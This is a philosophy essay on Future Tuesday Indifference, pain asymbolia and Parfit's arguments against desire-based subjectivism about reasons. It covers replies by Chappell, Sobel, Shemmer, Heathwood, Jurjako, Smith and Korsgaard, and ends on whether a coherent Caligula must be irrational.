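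If Kahane is right, Indy's calm must change his experience. A burn on Tuesday may give him the same sensation as a burn on Wednesday, but the two experiences as a whole must differ, because he suffers during only one of them.

### What pain asymbolia shows

Some patients with brain damage, usually near the insular cortex, appear to feel pain without minding it. This rare condition is called pain asymbolia. Klein and Duval trace the term to a case study of one such patient that Schilder and Stengel published in 1928. The philosopher Nikola Grahek drew on this case and later ones to argue that these patients feel pain and recognise it as pain, but that it does not move them to protect themselves.

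If Grahek is right, some people have the combination that Street gives to Indy, although they have it all the time rather than once a week. But Griffith and Kind, in *Painasymbolia is not pain* (2023), argue that the clinical evidence does not support his interpretation and that its defenders end up contradicting themselves. Duval and Klein (2025) find these criticisms fairly weak, and add that settling the matter requires deciding how to classify asymbolia as a neurological condition.

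Even those who agree that the patients feel pain disagree about what is missing. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies, and he links the condition to depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves. On his account, asymbolia shows how a person's relationship to his pain can break down, rather than what pain itself is like. If Klein is right, a man who became asymbolic every Tuesday would be indifferent to more than pain. On that day he might not care whether the surgeon damaged his leg, and he would need someone to look after him. Indy would therefore be stranger and more vulnerable than the comparison with a monk suggests.

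Asymbolia may show that people can have the sensation of pain without disliking it, but on any interpretation it does not show that anyone can have the whole experience of agony and not care about it. Philosophers used to rely on patients who said after frontal lobotomies that they still felt pain but no longer minded it. Kahane warns that it is unclear whether these patients were completely indifferent. More importantly, nobody has given a reason to think that their total experience was the same as that of someone who is suffering. The second objection also applies to asymbolia.

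Many people would say that pain does not harm someone it does not bother. *Passé Pains* defends the view that pains are bad just because of how they feel, but describes this as the main problem for that view. Suppose you knew that you would have asymbolia next Tuesday, so that pain would not bother you, and that you would recover by Wednesday. You could sensibly have a painful operation on Tuesday, if someone could keep you safe. But you would choose Tuesday because you expected not to suffer then, and if you expected the condition on Thursday instead, you would choose Thursday.

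### Chappell's reply

Chappell thinks the same is true of Indy. Indy's detachment does not depend on what day he believes it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no way of telling the time, he might notice that his pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He experiences pain differently on Tuesdays, so his preference may be a response to that difference rather than to the day. He may simply have the ordinary preference for feeling "pain" when it will not make him suffer.

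Chappell argues that we have to hold everything else equal to test whether indifference to Tuesdays is irrational. In what he calls the pure version of the case, the agent's psychology is the same on every day of the week. The agent's preferences refer to Tuesday under that description, so his beliefs about the date affect how he behaves. If he wrongly thinks it is not Tuesday, pain will feel as agonising to him as it does on other days. The experiences he compares must also be exactly alike in every way he could notice.

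Chappell then offers the agent a choice involving an experience machine, an imaginary device that can give a person any experience at all.

1. On Tuesday, the machine gives him the total experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

Chappell asks whether Indy would choose intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday, and argues that either answer is bad for Street's argument. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, since someone who truly was would by definition choose Tuesday. His concern had not shown before because he does not normally suffer on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent, but he no longer seems reasonable. He seemed reasonable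 before only because we assumed that his choices spared him suffering.

We often learn what someone prefers by asking about conditions he has never faced, so the machine can be a fair test of Indy's preferences even if it takes him out of the only conditions in which his attitude makes sense. For example, a traveller who always flies with the cheapest airline may believe that he is loyal to it. We can fairly test this by asking whether he would still choose it at twice the price, even if the price never changes.

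### Whether the deception spoils the test

The pure agent might turn down the first option because he hates the idea of being brainwashed. Chappell could easily fix this by having the machine deceive him in both options, for example by making him think on Wednesday that it is Thursday. The options would then differ only in the day and the amount of suffering.

It is harder to remove the difficulty that the man desperately wants the machine to stop while it is running on Tuesday. Chappell set aside the midnight version partly because the man's earlier stages made an unwilling later stage suffer, and the man who chooses the machine does this too. Here, though, his Tuesday stage is unwilling only because he is wrong about the date, so a Humean who looks to what people would want if they knew the facts can say that the choice respects his informed preferences. But it would be little comfort to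 tell him that he would not mind if he knew what day it was. His mistake does not make his suffering any less bad, and he suffers because he earlier agreed to be deceived.

Chappell probably needs the deception, because it allows the man to fully experience agony on a Tuesday without changing his underlying attitude to Tuesdays. If the machine instead blocked the man's detachment but let him know that it was Tuesday, he might or might not want the suffering to stop. If he did, he would lack the constant indifference to Tuesdays that the pure version requires. If he did not, it would be unclear whether he was really in agony, because disliking a sensation seems to involve at least some motivation to be rid of it.

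### Whether anyone can imagine the pure agent

Street could reply that the pure agent is the kind of thinly described character she warned against. A commenter on Chappell's post agreed that the agent seems irrational, but admitted to filling in details the story leaves open. The commenter suspected that careful thought might rule some of those details out.

Some of the details are strange. Suppose the agent is having an operation on what he believes is a Tuesday, and is bearing it calmly. A nurse mentions that it is Wednesday, and he begins to scream. This is conceivable, because beliefs affect how much people mind their pain. A runner may mind the ache in her legs much more if she starts to think that she has injured herself. Her belief is about what the ache means for her, though, and the date has no such meaning for the pure agent. If he thought of Tuesday as a holy day on which suffering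 purifies the soul, he would have a further value that explained his choice, and he would no longer be the man in the example.

But adding detail does not always make him harder to imagine. Suppose there are clinics on either side of a time-zone border, and it is 12:30 a.m. on Tuesday in the eastern clinic and 11:30 p.m. on Monday in the western one. The machine can now give him twenty minutes of intense suffering in the east or twenty minutes of moderate suffering in the west, and in either place he will not know what day it is while he suffers. He chooses the east because it is already Tuesday there, and we can easily follow both his choice and his reason for it.

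He also looks more foolish in this version than in the original. If Street's method worked for every eccentric, adding detail should make this one seem saner, as it did with Indy. But the only details that would do so change the case, by giving him a religious belief or sparing him the suffering.

### What a Humean may still say

The pure agent chooses the intense suffering because Chappell has defined him as someone who would. The test therefore cannot prove that the choice is irrational. It rules out the excuse that the agent will not really suffer, but readers must still judge whether the choice is irrational. To Chappell, genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

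A Humean can explain this reaction without accepting it. The thought of intense suffering horrifies nearly everyone, and that horror is hard to put aside when imagining a man who does not share it. This may be right, but the Humean then has to treat Indy the same way. Street's defence of him relies on his seeming sane when we imagine him fully. If our reactions to imagined people mostly reflect our own concerns, Indy may seem sane only because he avoids suffering, as we would. It would be unfair to trust these reactions only when they favour the eccentric.

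Street's defenders could also accept that Indy would choose the moderate suffering on Wednesday. They would then have to admit that he is not an example of Future Tuesday Indifference as Chappell understands it, but they could still say he shows how easily a short description of someone's choices can mislead us about whether that person is rational. This is a useful warning, but to defend the pure agent, a Humean has to say that a man who knowingly chooses the worse suffering because it falls on a Tuesday may be making no mistake.

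Other subjectivists might prefer to concede that he is irrational. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell notes that a sophisticated subjectivist can accept a requirement to treat like cases alike, since it governs only combinations of desires. The subjectivist could then say that the pure agent is incoherent, because he wants to avoid a feeling on six days of the week and is indifferent to exactly the same feeling on the seventh.

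But the subjectivist then faces Broome's problem of deciding which differences between outcomes can justify a preference. Pointing out that the experiences feel the same isn't enough to solve it, because people sometimes prefer one of two experiences that feel equally good. The opera lover might prefer an evening of Verdi to an evening of pop music that he would enjoy just as much if his tastes were rewired. Chappell suspects that Parfit would have to call this preference unreasonable, but many people will sympathise with it. The opera lover can at least say that Verdi's music is better, while the Tuesday man can only mention the day. If the subjectivist thinks this makes the opera lover's preference more reasonable, she is no longer judging only whether each man's desires fit together.

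## Whether theories based on desire can condemn indifference to agony

Many subjectivists accept that someone who cares nothing for other people may have no reason to treat them well. The case of the man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays suggests that they must also accept that someone may have no reason to avoid his own agony, which is harder to accept. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used this difficulty to argue against subjectivism. He also gave arguments about people who want agony for its own sake and about why informed desires should count for more than uninformed ones.

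### The Agony Argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony that he would otherwise suffer later.
2. If subjectivism is true, a person has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve a desire that he has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. Someone could deliberate ideally and still have no such desire.
4. So if subjectivism is true, that person has no reason now to avoid his future agony.
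5. So subjectivism is false.

Deliberating ideally means knowing the relevant facts, imagining them fully and making no mistakes in reasoning. It does not include wanting anything in particular.

One might object that nobody is in agony unless they strongly want it to stop. Parfit replies that they may not have this desire until the agony begins. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* discusses Parfit's example of a smoker who does not care about her more distant future and would not even after informed deliberation. If she gets lung cancer, it will frustrate many strong desires that she does not yet have.

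Better information would change most people like her. Henry Sidgwick described future pain as "foreseen but not fore felt", and a smoker who could feel in advance what cancer is like might well quit. But Sidgwick doubted that this would work on everyone, and Sobel (2011) grants this in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. He adds that subjectivism is about the reasons of all possible agents, so it would not help the theory if every human being happened to respond to the information.

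### Whether disliking is a kind of desiring

A subjectivist might answer that agony already includes a desire, which supplies the reason. Parfit tries to block this answer by distinguishing, as Kahane does, disliking a sensation from wanting to avoid the state of disliking it. A man with a burnt hand gets what he wants if the sensation stops or if he stops minding it, but nothing could fulfil his dislike. He can also dislike only what he is feeling now. Parfit thinks that people have no reason to like or dislike any sensation, but that disliking one makes their state bad and gives them a reason to end it, which desires cannot do.

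Sobel replies that these contrasts separate disliking from only one kind of desire. Some other desires may also concern only what a person is feeling now. Sobel also asks how we could tell that the man dislikes the burn more than a bruise. The obvious way is to find out which he would rather not be feeling, just because of how each one feels. If the strength of a dislike always matches such a preference, a subjectivist can account for the same reasons whether or not the dislike and the preference are the same state.

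Roger Crisp offers the counterexample of someone who has never been in serious pain and might briefly want to feel it for its novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel answers that this person wants something new, not the feeling itself.

If Sobel is right, a man in agony has a reason, based on his own desires, to end it. The subjectivist still has to explain why the man had a reason to prevent the agony the day before.

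### Sobel's appeal to future desires

Sobel relies on what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, according to which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help himself get it. When the smoker is ill, she will have a reason to be free of pain, so she has a reason to stop smoking today. The man who will hate his operation on Tuesday has a reason on Monday to move it. Street's Indy has no such reason, because he will not dislike the sensation when it comes.

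Michael Smith derives a desire to avoid future agony from coherence, whereas Sobel makes the transfer of reasons part of ideal deliberation. On Sobel's view, someone who gives no weight to his later agony is deliberating badly. A subjectivist who accepts Sobel's principle can therefore say that this person is irrational, not just that he ignores a reason he has.

Parfit denies that subjectivists can use a principle like this, since it applies to people who do not care about their future. Sobel answers that subjectivists have always accepted some principles that apply whatever a person wants, such as the requirement to have transitive preferences. The claim that desires give reasons is one of them, because a subjectivist thinks it holds even for people who reject it. Sobel's principle doesn't single out anything as worth wanting. It gives a person no guidance unless he cares about something,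 for no good reason, at some point in his life. By contrast, a principle that everyone must help people in distress might require a person to do things that serve nothing he ever cares about.

If future desires count, past ones might seem to count too. Suppose a boy of five wants to drive a fire engine when he is fifty, but by fifty he has lost interest. At that age he surely has no reason to drive one. Sobel points out that his principle does not settle which desires give reasons. Perhaps only desires about what is happening to us at the time do. The man would then have no reason to drive a fire engine, so the boy had no future reason to prepare for. But if he will be in agony at fifty, he will want it to stop then, so the boy has a reason to prevent it.

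The principle does not extend to the pain of others. Thomas Nagel asked why a person who must heed his own later concerns need not heed everyone's. Sobel replies that a theory of an agent's reasons should take account of all the agent's concerns, and that an agent lasts through time. The ruler therefore has a reason to look after his teeth, because he will one day hate his own toothache, but he may have none to spare his prisoner, whose pain he will never feel. Anyone who agrees with Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* that personal identity is not what matters will doubt that identity can make so much difference to the ruler's reasons.

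The principle could even count in favour of cruelty. Suppose a kind man knows he will become vicious and want to torture people. If he will then have a reason to torture them, the principle as stated gives him a reason to start preparing now. Sobel sets aside cases in which someone's present values oppose his future ones, and admits they need more discussion.

### Whether this is still subjectivism

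Heathwood objects that Sobel's view loses the support of the main arguments for subjectivism. Bernard Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and a desire the smoker does not yet have, and could not acquire by deliberating, cannot explain anything she does today. Others argue that a reason must motivate a person to some degree once she has thought it through, or that "she has a reason to stop" just means that sound deliberation would motivate her to stop. A fourth argument appeals to naturalism, the view that the only facts are of the kind science studies. Reasons fit easily into this view if their force is just the motivating force of a desire. All four arguments connect present reasons with present motivation. Heathwood thinks that if the smoker has a reason to stop that no amount of thought could make her care about, she has it no matter what she cares about,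 which is what objectivists believe.

Sobel replies that Williams's argument requires only that a reason be able to move people who deliberate soundly. If sound deliberation includes giving weight to one's later concerns, a smoker who deliberated soundly would be moved by hers. This reply leaves open whether sound deliberation does include that, and Christine Korsgaard had already argued that we cannot settle what counts as sound deliberation by asking what motivates people.

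Sobel also argues that the best forms of subjectivism already give up the link between reasons and motivation. Many subjectivists hold that a person's reasons depend on what a fully informed version of herself would want her to do. An ignorant person may then have a reason to read up on a subject, even though she may not care about it and her informed self, who already knows it, has no motive to read about it. If Parfit still insists that the resulting view is not subjectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the name and keep the view. This seems right in the ruler's case, because whatever the view is called, all his reasons ultimately come from attitudes that he has no reason to have.

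### Shemmer's defence of present desires

In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) describes a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may end up disabled and will curse his younger self for the rest of his life. He knows this but does not care. Shemmer holds that only present desires are fundamental sources of reasons, so a person who really doesn't care about his future pain may have no reason to be careful.

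Sobel defends his principle by saying that a person who follows it serves his own concerns. Shemmer objects that this defense assumes future concerns already count, though he admits that assuming only present concerns count would be equally circular. He also doesn't think it matters that the future concerns will belong to the same person. My birthday in ten years will be mine, but that doesn't mean I should celebrate it today. Someone who expects to lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money need not start helping that future self get rich.

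Shemmer also doubts that Sobel can say how much future reasons should weigh. People differ widely in how much they care about pain a year or sixty years from now, and we don't usually call them irrational. The least arbitrary answer would be that future reasons weigh as much as present ones, but nobody treats them that way. This objection is weaker against Parfit, who is willing to say that nearly everyone is open to criticism for caring less about distant pain.

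Shemmer still has to explain why future pain so often seems to give us reason to act against what we want now. Most people have some present concern for their future, but a momentary desire can be much stronger. One could adopt a policy of resisting temptation and save time by not reconsidering it. But suppose someone's policy is to drink no more than two glasses of wine with friends. If the conversation turns to drinking policies and she has time to think hers through, saving time no longer gives her a reason to keep it.

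Shemmer's own explanation is that people often misjudge what they care about. Temptation, anger or social pressure can make a passing desire look like a deep concern, which he calls the guise of caring. More time to think does not help someone who starts with the wrong idea of what matters to him. Such a person may therefore have a reason to treat his future reasons as present ones, and to protect this policy as a constitution protects certain laws. If overturning a law takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote against it has only three-quarters of its usual weight. A person can similarly give less weight to desires he has grounds to distrust, even when deciding whether to keep the policy.

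Shemmer gives the example of Ilya, a twenty-year-old planning a road trip with friends who may press him to drive too fast. Suppose his desire to speed seems to have a strength of 8 when they taunt him, and his concern for his future a strength of 7. If he counts the desire to speed at three-quarters of its apparent strength, it falls to 6 and he slows down. If its apparent strength were 12, it would still count as 9 and outweigh his concern for his future.

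This explains why future pain gives reasons to people like Ilya, who care about their future but are liable to forget it. It gives no reason to avoid Tuesday's agony to a man who sees his own concerns accurately and does not care about that agony. It might give a hot-tempered ruler a reason to restrain himself if his rage hides a real concern for his subjects, but an ideally coherent ruler with monstrous ends has no such concern.

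Shemmer therefore has to deny that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. Like Street, he can say that the claim that they do seems obvious only because almost everyone wants to avoid agony. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If agony did give everyone a reason to avoid it, we would also expect almost everyone to want to.

### Heathwood's combined view

Heathwood accepts that desires help to make experiences pleasant or painful, but denies that they give reasons. On his account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants to be having it while she has it. His example is a perfume that smells lovely at first and later becomes sickening. The smell may stay the same while her attitude to it changes. Kahane would reply that the change in attitude is also a change in how the whole experience feels.

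This account might seem to count against objectivism. If you order chocolate ice cream because you prefer it to vanilla, your desire seems to give you the reason. An objectivist can reply that you have a reason to order the chocolate because you will enjoy it more. But if enjoying it consists partly in wanting the taste, the reason still seems to come from a desire.

Heathwood's first answer is that the desire that is part of the enjoyment lies in the future, and he thinks subjectivists can appeal only to present desires. His second is that this desire is only one part of what gives the reason. He compares this with the view that knowledge is worth having. Nobody can know something unless it is true, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make things true. Similarly, a taste combined with a desire for it may be worth having, though neither is worth having alone.

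Sobel finds Heathwood's view hard to distinguish from subjectivism. If two people have the same taste in their mouths and only one wants it, only that one has a reason to seek it. Nothing about the taste makes it worth wanting, so the reason seems to come entirely from the desire. Heathwood believes that subjectivist reasons are arbitrary because they rest on desires that people have no reason to have, and that his view avoids this because enjoyment is a good state to be in. Sobel replies that a subjectivist can equally say that getting what one wants is a good state to be in.

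Heathwood treats welfare in the same way. He defends the view that getting what we want makes our lives go well, provided we still want it when we get it. Richard Brandt observed that a man turning fifty gains nothing from a roller-coaster ride he last wanted at six. Since our acts affect only the future, whether an act will benefit us depends on the desires we will have after acting.

The smoker and the Tuesday man therefore have reasons to avoid their future pain even if they could never come to care about it now. Sobel agrees, but Heathwood's objectivism can also extend to other people. An objectivist can say that a bystander in Heathwood's example, who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond, has a reason to save the child even if nobody could make him care. An objectivist can likewise say that the prisoner's agony gives the ruler a reason to stop. This conclusion comes from the objectivist's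 view of reasons, not from the account of pleasure, since someone could accept that account and still think that only his own pleasures and pains give him reasons.

### The All or None Argument

The smoker lacks a desire that she ought to have. Parfit's next argument concerns people who have a desire for something terrible.

1. If desires give reasons for acting, all that matters is whether an act would fulfil a final desire that the person has now after ideal deliberation. What the desire is for makes no difference.
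2. So either all such desires give reasons or none of them do.
3. If all of them did, someone could have a decisive reason to cause himself agony for its own sake.
4. Nobody could have such a reason.
5. So desires never give reasons.

Parfit's example concerns a person's own agony, but a subjectivist who thinks all such desires give reasons must also say that the ruler's desire for other people's agony gives him a reason to torture them.

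A subjectivist can reject the claim that she must count all desires or none. Those who follow Shemmer count only informed desires that the person endorses. In an earlier paper, Shemmer points out that most people have a policy of not treating a fleeting desire as a reason if satisfying it will hurt them later, so a sudden urge to be in pain would give them no reason to seek pain. But the argument can be restated with "all endorsed desires" in place of "all such desires". Someone who really endorsed a desire for agony would have a reason to seek it, and Shemmer accepts this. He thinks Parfit's confidence that such a person would have no reason rests on intuitions formed from limited experience.

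Sobel has a different reply, which starts from Parfit's own view that a person's likes and dislikes give reasons although nobody has a reason to have them. If likes and dislikes are desires, some desires give reasons, and Parfit must give up his conclusion. Parfit also complains that subjectivist theories are "built on sand" because every chain of desires starts with one that the person has no reason to have. The same point weakens this complaint, since his own account of why agony matters starts with a dislike that nobody has a reason to have.

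Sobel's view also suggests a way to exclude the desire for one's own agony without judging its object. Suppose that only desires for what one is getting at the time are ultimate sources of reasons. Someone who wants to be in agony next week would then get no reason from that desire, and would have a strong reason to avoid the agony because he will hate it when it comes. Sobel mentions this restriction without endorsing it. Shemmer objects that it is ad hoc, since Sobel gives no rationale for it, and implausible, since most of what we want for its own sake lies in the future. The restriction would not affect the ruler, who wants his victims to suffer while they are suffering and will still want this next week.

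### The Incoherence Argument

Most subjectivists say that reasons depend on informed desires, and Parfit's remaining argument is that they cannot explain why. The argument concerns three claims. Jurjako (2026) uses Parfit's labels for them, M, N and O, in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*.

- M: People have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the final desires they would have, or would want themselves to have, if they had rationally considered all the relevant facts.
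- N: Before making an important decision, people ought to learn more about the possible outcomes, so that their desires are better informed.
- O: Outcomes may have features that themselves give people reasons to want to produce or prevent them.

Parfit thinks it makes sense to give informed desires more authority only if the facts about an outcome can themselves give us reasons to want it or fear it. If nothing about an operation could give a patient such a reason, a desire formed after studying the facts would have no more authority than one formed in ignorance. Subjectivists give informed desires more authority but must deny that the facts themselves can give us these reasons, so their position undermines itself.

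Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, suggests that a subjectivist might accept N as good advice without accepting O, because N concerns how people should make decisions, while M and O concern what makes it true that they have reasons. This doesn't explain why M refers to informed desires, a question David Enoch pressed in "Why Idealize?" (2005).

We trust a good thermometer more than a faulty one because the temperature does not depend on either of them. An objectivist can similarly say that informed desires are better guides to reasons that exist independently of what anyone wants. If desires instead create reasons, there are no independent reasons for them to guide us to. Enoch returned to the problem in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, where he observed that philosophers who explain normative facts by people's responses rarely count all of their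 actual responses.

Subjectivists often answer with an example from Williams. A woman wants a gin and tonic, and the barman hands her a glass that contains petrol. She seems to have no reason to drink it, and she would not want to if she knew what it was. But Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that a simpler subjectivism can handle the puzzle. As Jurjako explains Reitsma's view, the woman's actual desire is for gin, and drinking petrol will not satisfy it. Jurjako replies that Reitsma is idealising too, because asking what is advisable for her means asking what a better-informed version of her would advise.

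Reitsma seems to be right about this case. It is an ordinary fact that petrol won't satisfy a desire for gin, and we can establish it without imagining an adviser. Idealisation makes a difference only when information would change what someone wants for its own sake. The smoker would be such a case if a vivid experience of cancer would make her care about her future, and Enoch's question remains for cases like hers.

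Sobel answers that a desire based on accurate information is more fully a desire for the thing as it really is. Someone who wants durian without knowing how it tastes may really want something he imagines. This also explains why we trust people's desires most in matters of taste, where they know exactly what they are responding to. A subjectivist can use this answer because it doesn't assume that the thing is worth wanting. But it doesn't help with someone who already knows what agony is like and is still indifferent to having it later.

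### Jurjako and his critics

*Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako 2024) defends a form of idealised subjectivism, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if, when rational, she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. Jurjako answers Parfit by replacing O with the claim that features of outcomes give people reasons because of what those people are like. The painfulness of an operation can then be a patient's reason to avoid it, because she would be disposed to avoid it on that basis if she were rational. It also makes sense for her to investigate the operation first, since she may not yet know what she would be responding to.

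Jurjako offers two replies to Enoch. The first grants that people ordinarily think of reasons as objective but proposes that they revise this view, much as discoveries about vision have led some philosophers to conclude that colours depend on perceivers. The second denies that people ordinarily think this way and cites surveys in which their judgements about morality are not clearly objectivist. He thinks idealisation is justified either way, because it allows for a difference between seeming to have a reason and having one.

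At a symposium on the book in 2026, Tanyi questioned each of these moves. He argued that Jurjako's replacement for O makes M true by definition, as Jurjako concedes in the book. Saying that someone has a reason would then only restate a fact about her psychology, which is one of Parfit's main objections to naturalism. Tanyi also doubted that Jurjako could keep his reply to Parfit while suggesting, as he does in the book, that "reason" may be indefinable. Jurjako answered that he had worded the concession badly. He said that M can specify when claims about reasons are true without giving the meaning of "reason", just as an account of when things are green need not define "green".

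Tanyi also thought that people could give up objective colours much more easily than objective reasons. If reasons are not irreducibly normative, we may have eliminated them instead of revising our view of them. Jurjako replied that his account keeps a normative notion of rationality, since people can fail to meet its standards. Tanyi also objected that the surveys mostly concern morality, and that believing in objective morality is not the same as holding Enoch's theory of reasons. Jurjako answered that even neutral results would count against Enoch, who claims that normative talk presupposes objectivism. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but it doesn't show that the subjectivist interpretation is correct.

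None of this gives an indifferent agent a reason to care. Jurjako uses a thin notion of rationality, close to instrumental rationality, and says it does not guarantee that all rational people will agree. He expects most people, as social creatures, to find it reasonable to follow widely shared moral norms, but he does not claim that everyone will. If the Tuesday man remains indifferent when he is rational in this sense, he has no reason to avoid his agony, and the ruler may have no reason to stop torturing people.

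A subjectivist could reach different verdicts by adding requirements to rationality, as Sobel does when he requires people to give weight to their own later concerns. If she also required them to give weight to other people's pain, she could say that the ruler has a reason to stop. But his reasons would no longer depend only on what he values, and she would have to explain why rationality includes this requirement but not a requirement to value suffering.

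## Whether full coherence would rule out cruel ends

Some philosophers think they can show that a cruel person is irrational without defining rationality to include kindness. They argue that cruel ends conflict with something every agent already has, such as a need to value herself or an ability to form beliefs for good reasons. If so, a cruel person who became fully coherent would stop being cruel. Gibbard's imagined Caligula is the hardest case for them. He is coherent, wants only to make other people suffer, and has no hidden sympathy or moral principle that conflicts with this aim.

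### Treating like cases alike

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that we can criticise a person's final ends, the things she wants for their own sake, if they are not general enough or do not form a unified set. He modelled this on moral reasoning, in which people look for general principles that explain their particular judgements and revise whatever does not fit. Smith thought that a rational person is under similar pressure to revise her final ends.

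The appeal of this idea is clear from Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist, who helps flood victims only within a mile of his home. He thinks people matter less if they are farther away than that. A donor who cares about everyone might also give only locally, but as a policy for helping them, because she has little money and knows where it will do most good. A simple concern for people in distress would explain every gift the altruist makes, and the one-mile limit only complicates the explanation. The man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays has a similar gap in his concern for himself.

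One might try to extend this criticism to cruelty as follows.

1. A set of desires is more coherent if a few general desires explain the particular ones.
2. An exception that matches no important difference makes the set less coherent.
3. So the Tuesday man and the Within-a-Mile Altruist would be more coherent without their exceptions.
4. Anyone who cares about some people but not others makes an exception of the same kind. (Weakest step.)
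5. So a fully coherent person would care about everyone.

Suppose a selfish man values himself and a few friends, and we ask why strangers don't matter too. If he says that his friends matter because they can suffer and flourish, his reason applies equally to strangers. But he can say instead that they matter because they are his friends. We then have to judge whether being his friend is a difference worth caring about or is as arbitrary as living within a mile of him, and the ideal of unity does not help us judge that.

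We cannot avoid this judgement by treating every distinction as arbitrary. Someone who extends his concern from himself to all people could extend it to all animals, then from happiness to every other emotion, and then to every state of every object. The most uniform preferences would rank every outcome equally, and a person who had them would have no reason to do anything.

The argument also needs someone who already cares about other people, and Caligula doesn't. His desire is about as general as can be. He wants everyone else to suffer as much as possible, wherever and whenever they live. He makes an exception only for himself, and if that is a defect, he could cure it by wanting to suffer too. A tyrant who tortured only people within a mile of his palace would be less unified than Caligula, but he could become more unified by torturing people further away too.

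Smith saw in 1994 that unity was not enough, so he added that a desire is non-arbitrary only if every possible fully rational person would share it. Agreement among everyone who actually exists would not be enough, because it could be an accident. He expected fully rational people to agree because beliefs about what is desirable respond to argument, and a coherent person's desires follow those beliefs. On this view, if Caligula believed that suffering was desirable, argument would weaken that belief and he would lose his desire for suffering.

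In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls this part of his book a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and find good grounds, by their own standards, for rejecting them. One becomes a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree to. To decide which of them reasons ideally, we need to know whose premises are credible. Smith cannot give the obvious answer, that credible premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable. In the book he had blamed failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he could not define either without assuming which conclusions were right.

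If becoming fully coherent would not bring two decent philosophers to agree, it seems unlikely to make Caligula give up his cruel ends. He starts from premises that both philosophers would reject, but he can reason from them as carefully as they reason from theirs.

### Valuing humanity

Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) contains a more ambitious argument, because it starts from a commitment that even Caligula is supposed to share. Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to reflect on one's impulses and decide which to act on.

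1. People can reflect on their impulses, so they cannot act on an impulse without treating it as a reason.
2. To treat an impulse as a reason, a person needs a practical identity. This is a description under which she values herself, such as being a parent or a citizen.
3. She needs such an identity because she is human, so her particular identities can give her reasons only if she also values her own humanity.
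4. If she values her own humanity, she must treat other people's humanity as a source of reasons for her. (Weakest step.)
5. So nobody who acts at all can coherently give other people's humanity no weight.

Caligula must see himself as something, perhaps an emperor or a connoisseur of pain, or he would have no reason to torture anyone. Korsgaard thinks that once he understands why he needs such an identity, he has to value the kind of creature that needs one.

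Critics have attacked this third step too. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, reviews several objections. Rae Langton points out that the source of something good need not be good, since chicken manure can produce good roses. Similarly, Berys Gaut observes that a university president can confer degrees without having one. Michael Bukoski accuses Korsgaard of arguing in a circle. We can ask why being a parent matters, and then ask the same about whatever answer we give. Korsgaard says that only the value of humanity can end these questions, because it gives all our other identities their value. But her reason for saying it does so is that nothing else could end the questions.

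In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard holds that to value people is to confer value on what they choose or care about. Anyone who confers value on the things she chooses herself therefore already values herself. With this account, Korsgaard says, she no longer needs the general principle that a condition of all value must itself be valuable. This avoids the objection about the roses, but it makes the step from valuing oneself to valuing others look harder. By this definition, Caligula values himself but not his prisoners, because he treats his own choices as worth pursuing and not theirs.

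Gibbard replies that Caligula can be coherent without treating other people's humanity as a reason for him to act. He can agree that a prisoner's humanity gives the prisoner reasons to escape, just as his own gives him reasons to lock the door. Similarly, each of two bidders at an auction can understand why the other wants a painting without having any reason to let him have it.

Korsgaard had already granted the main point, writing that "consistency is not what forces us to share our reasons". She adds that even if an argument from consistency worked, it would show that I have an obligation to myself to treat you well, but not that I have one to you.

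### Whether reasons can be private

Korsgaard supports the step from oneself to others with a different argument, adapted from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose I use the sign "S" for a sensation that only I can identify, and only by my inclination to call it "S". Whenever I feel like saying "S", I will be right, so I can never misuse the sign. Wittgenstein concluded that such a sign would have no meaning, and that any language must be communicable in principle. Korsgaard thinks reasons resemble meanings. A person can fail to respond to a reason, just as she can misuse a word, so a reason cannot be an essentially private item in someone's mind.

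She also appeals to how hard it is to ignore other people. If someone calls your name, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are slighting them and will probably shout back an excuse. Now suppose that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You realise that you would not only dislike it but resent it, and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. You would think this simply because you are a person, so you must accept that your victim, also a person, can place the same obligation on you. In Korsgaard's view, you could escape this conclusion only by hearing the victim's words as mere noise, which nobody who knows the language can do. She extends the point to animals, whose cries are not mere noise either.

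But Caligula can understand the question rather than hear the words as noise. He wants to hear his victims scream because he knows screams express pain. He can answer honestly that he would hate to be tortured and would do anything to stop it. He would think his torturer had an obligation to stop only if he already believed torture was wrong, or that his own objections bound other people, and he believes neither. Most people would resent being tortured, but Caligula's indifference would be inconsistent only if he would resent it too.

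The comparison with language does not close this gap. Korsgaard accepts that Wittgenstein's argument allows someone to have a personal language, provided other people could learn it. By the same reasoning, Caligula can have personal reasons, provided other people could understand them, as his prisoners do.

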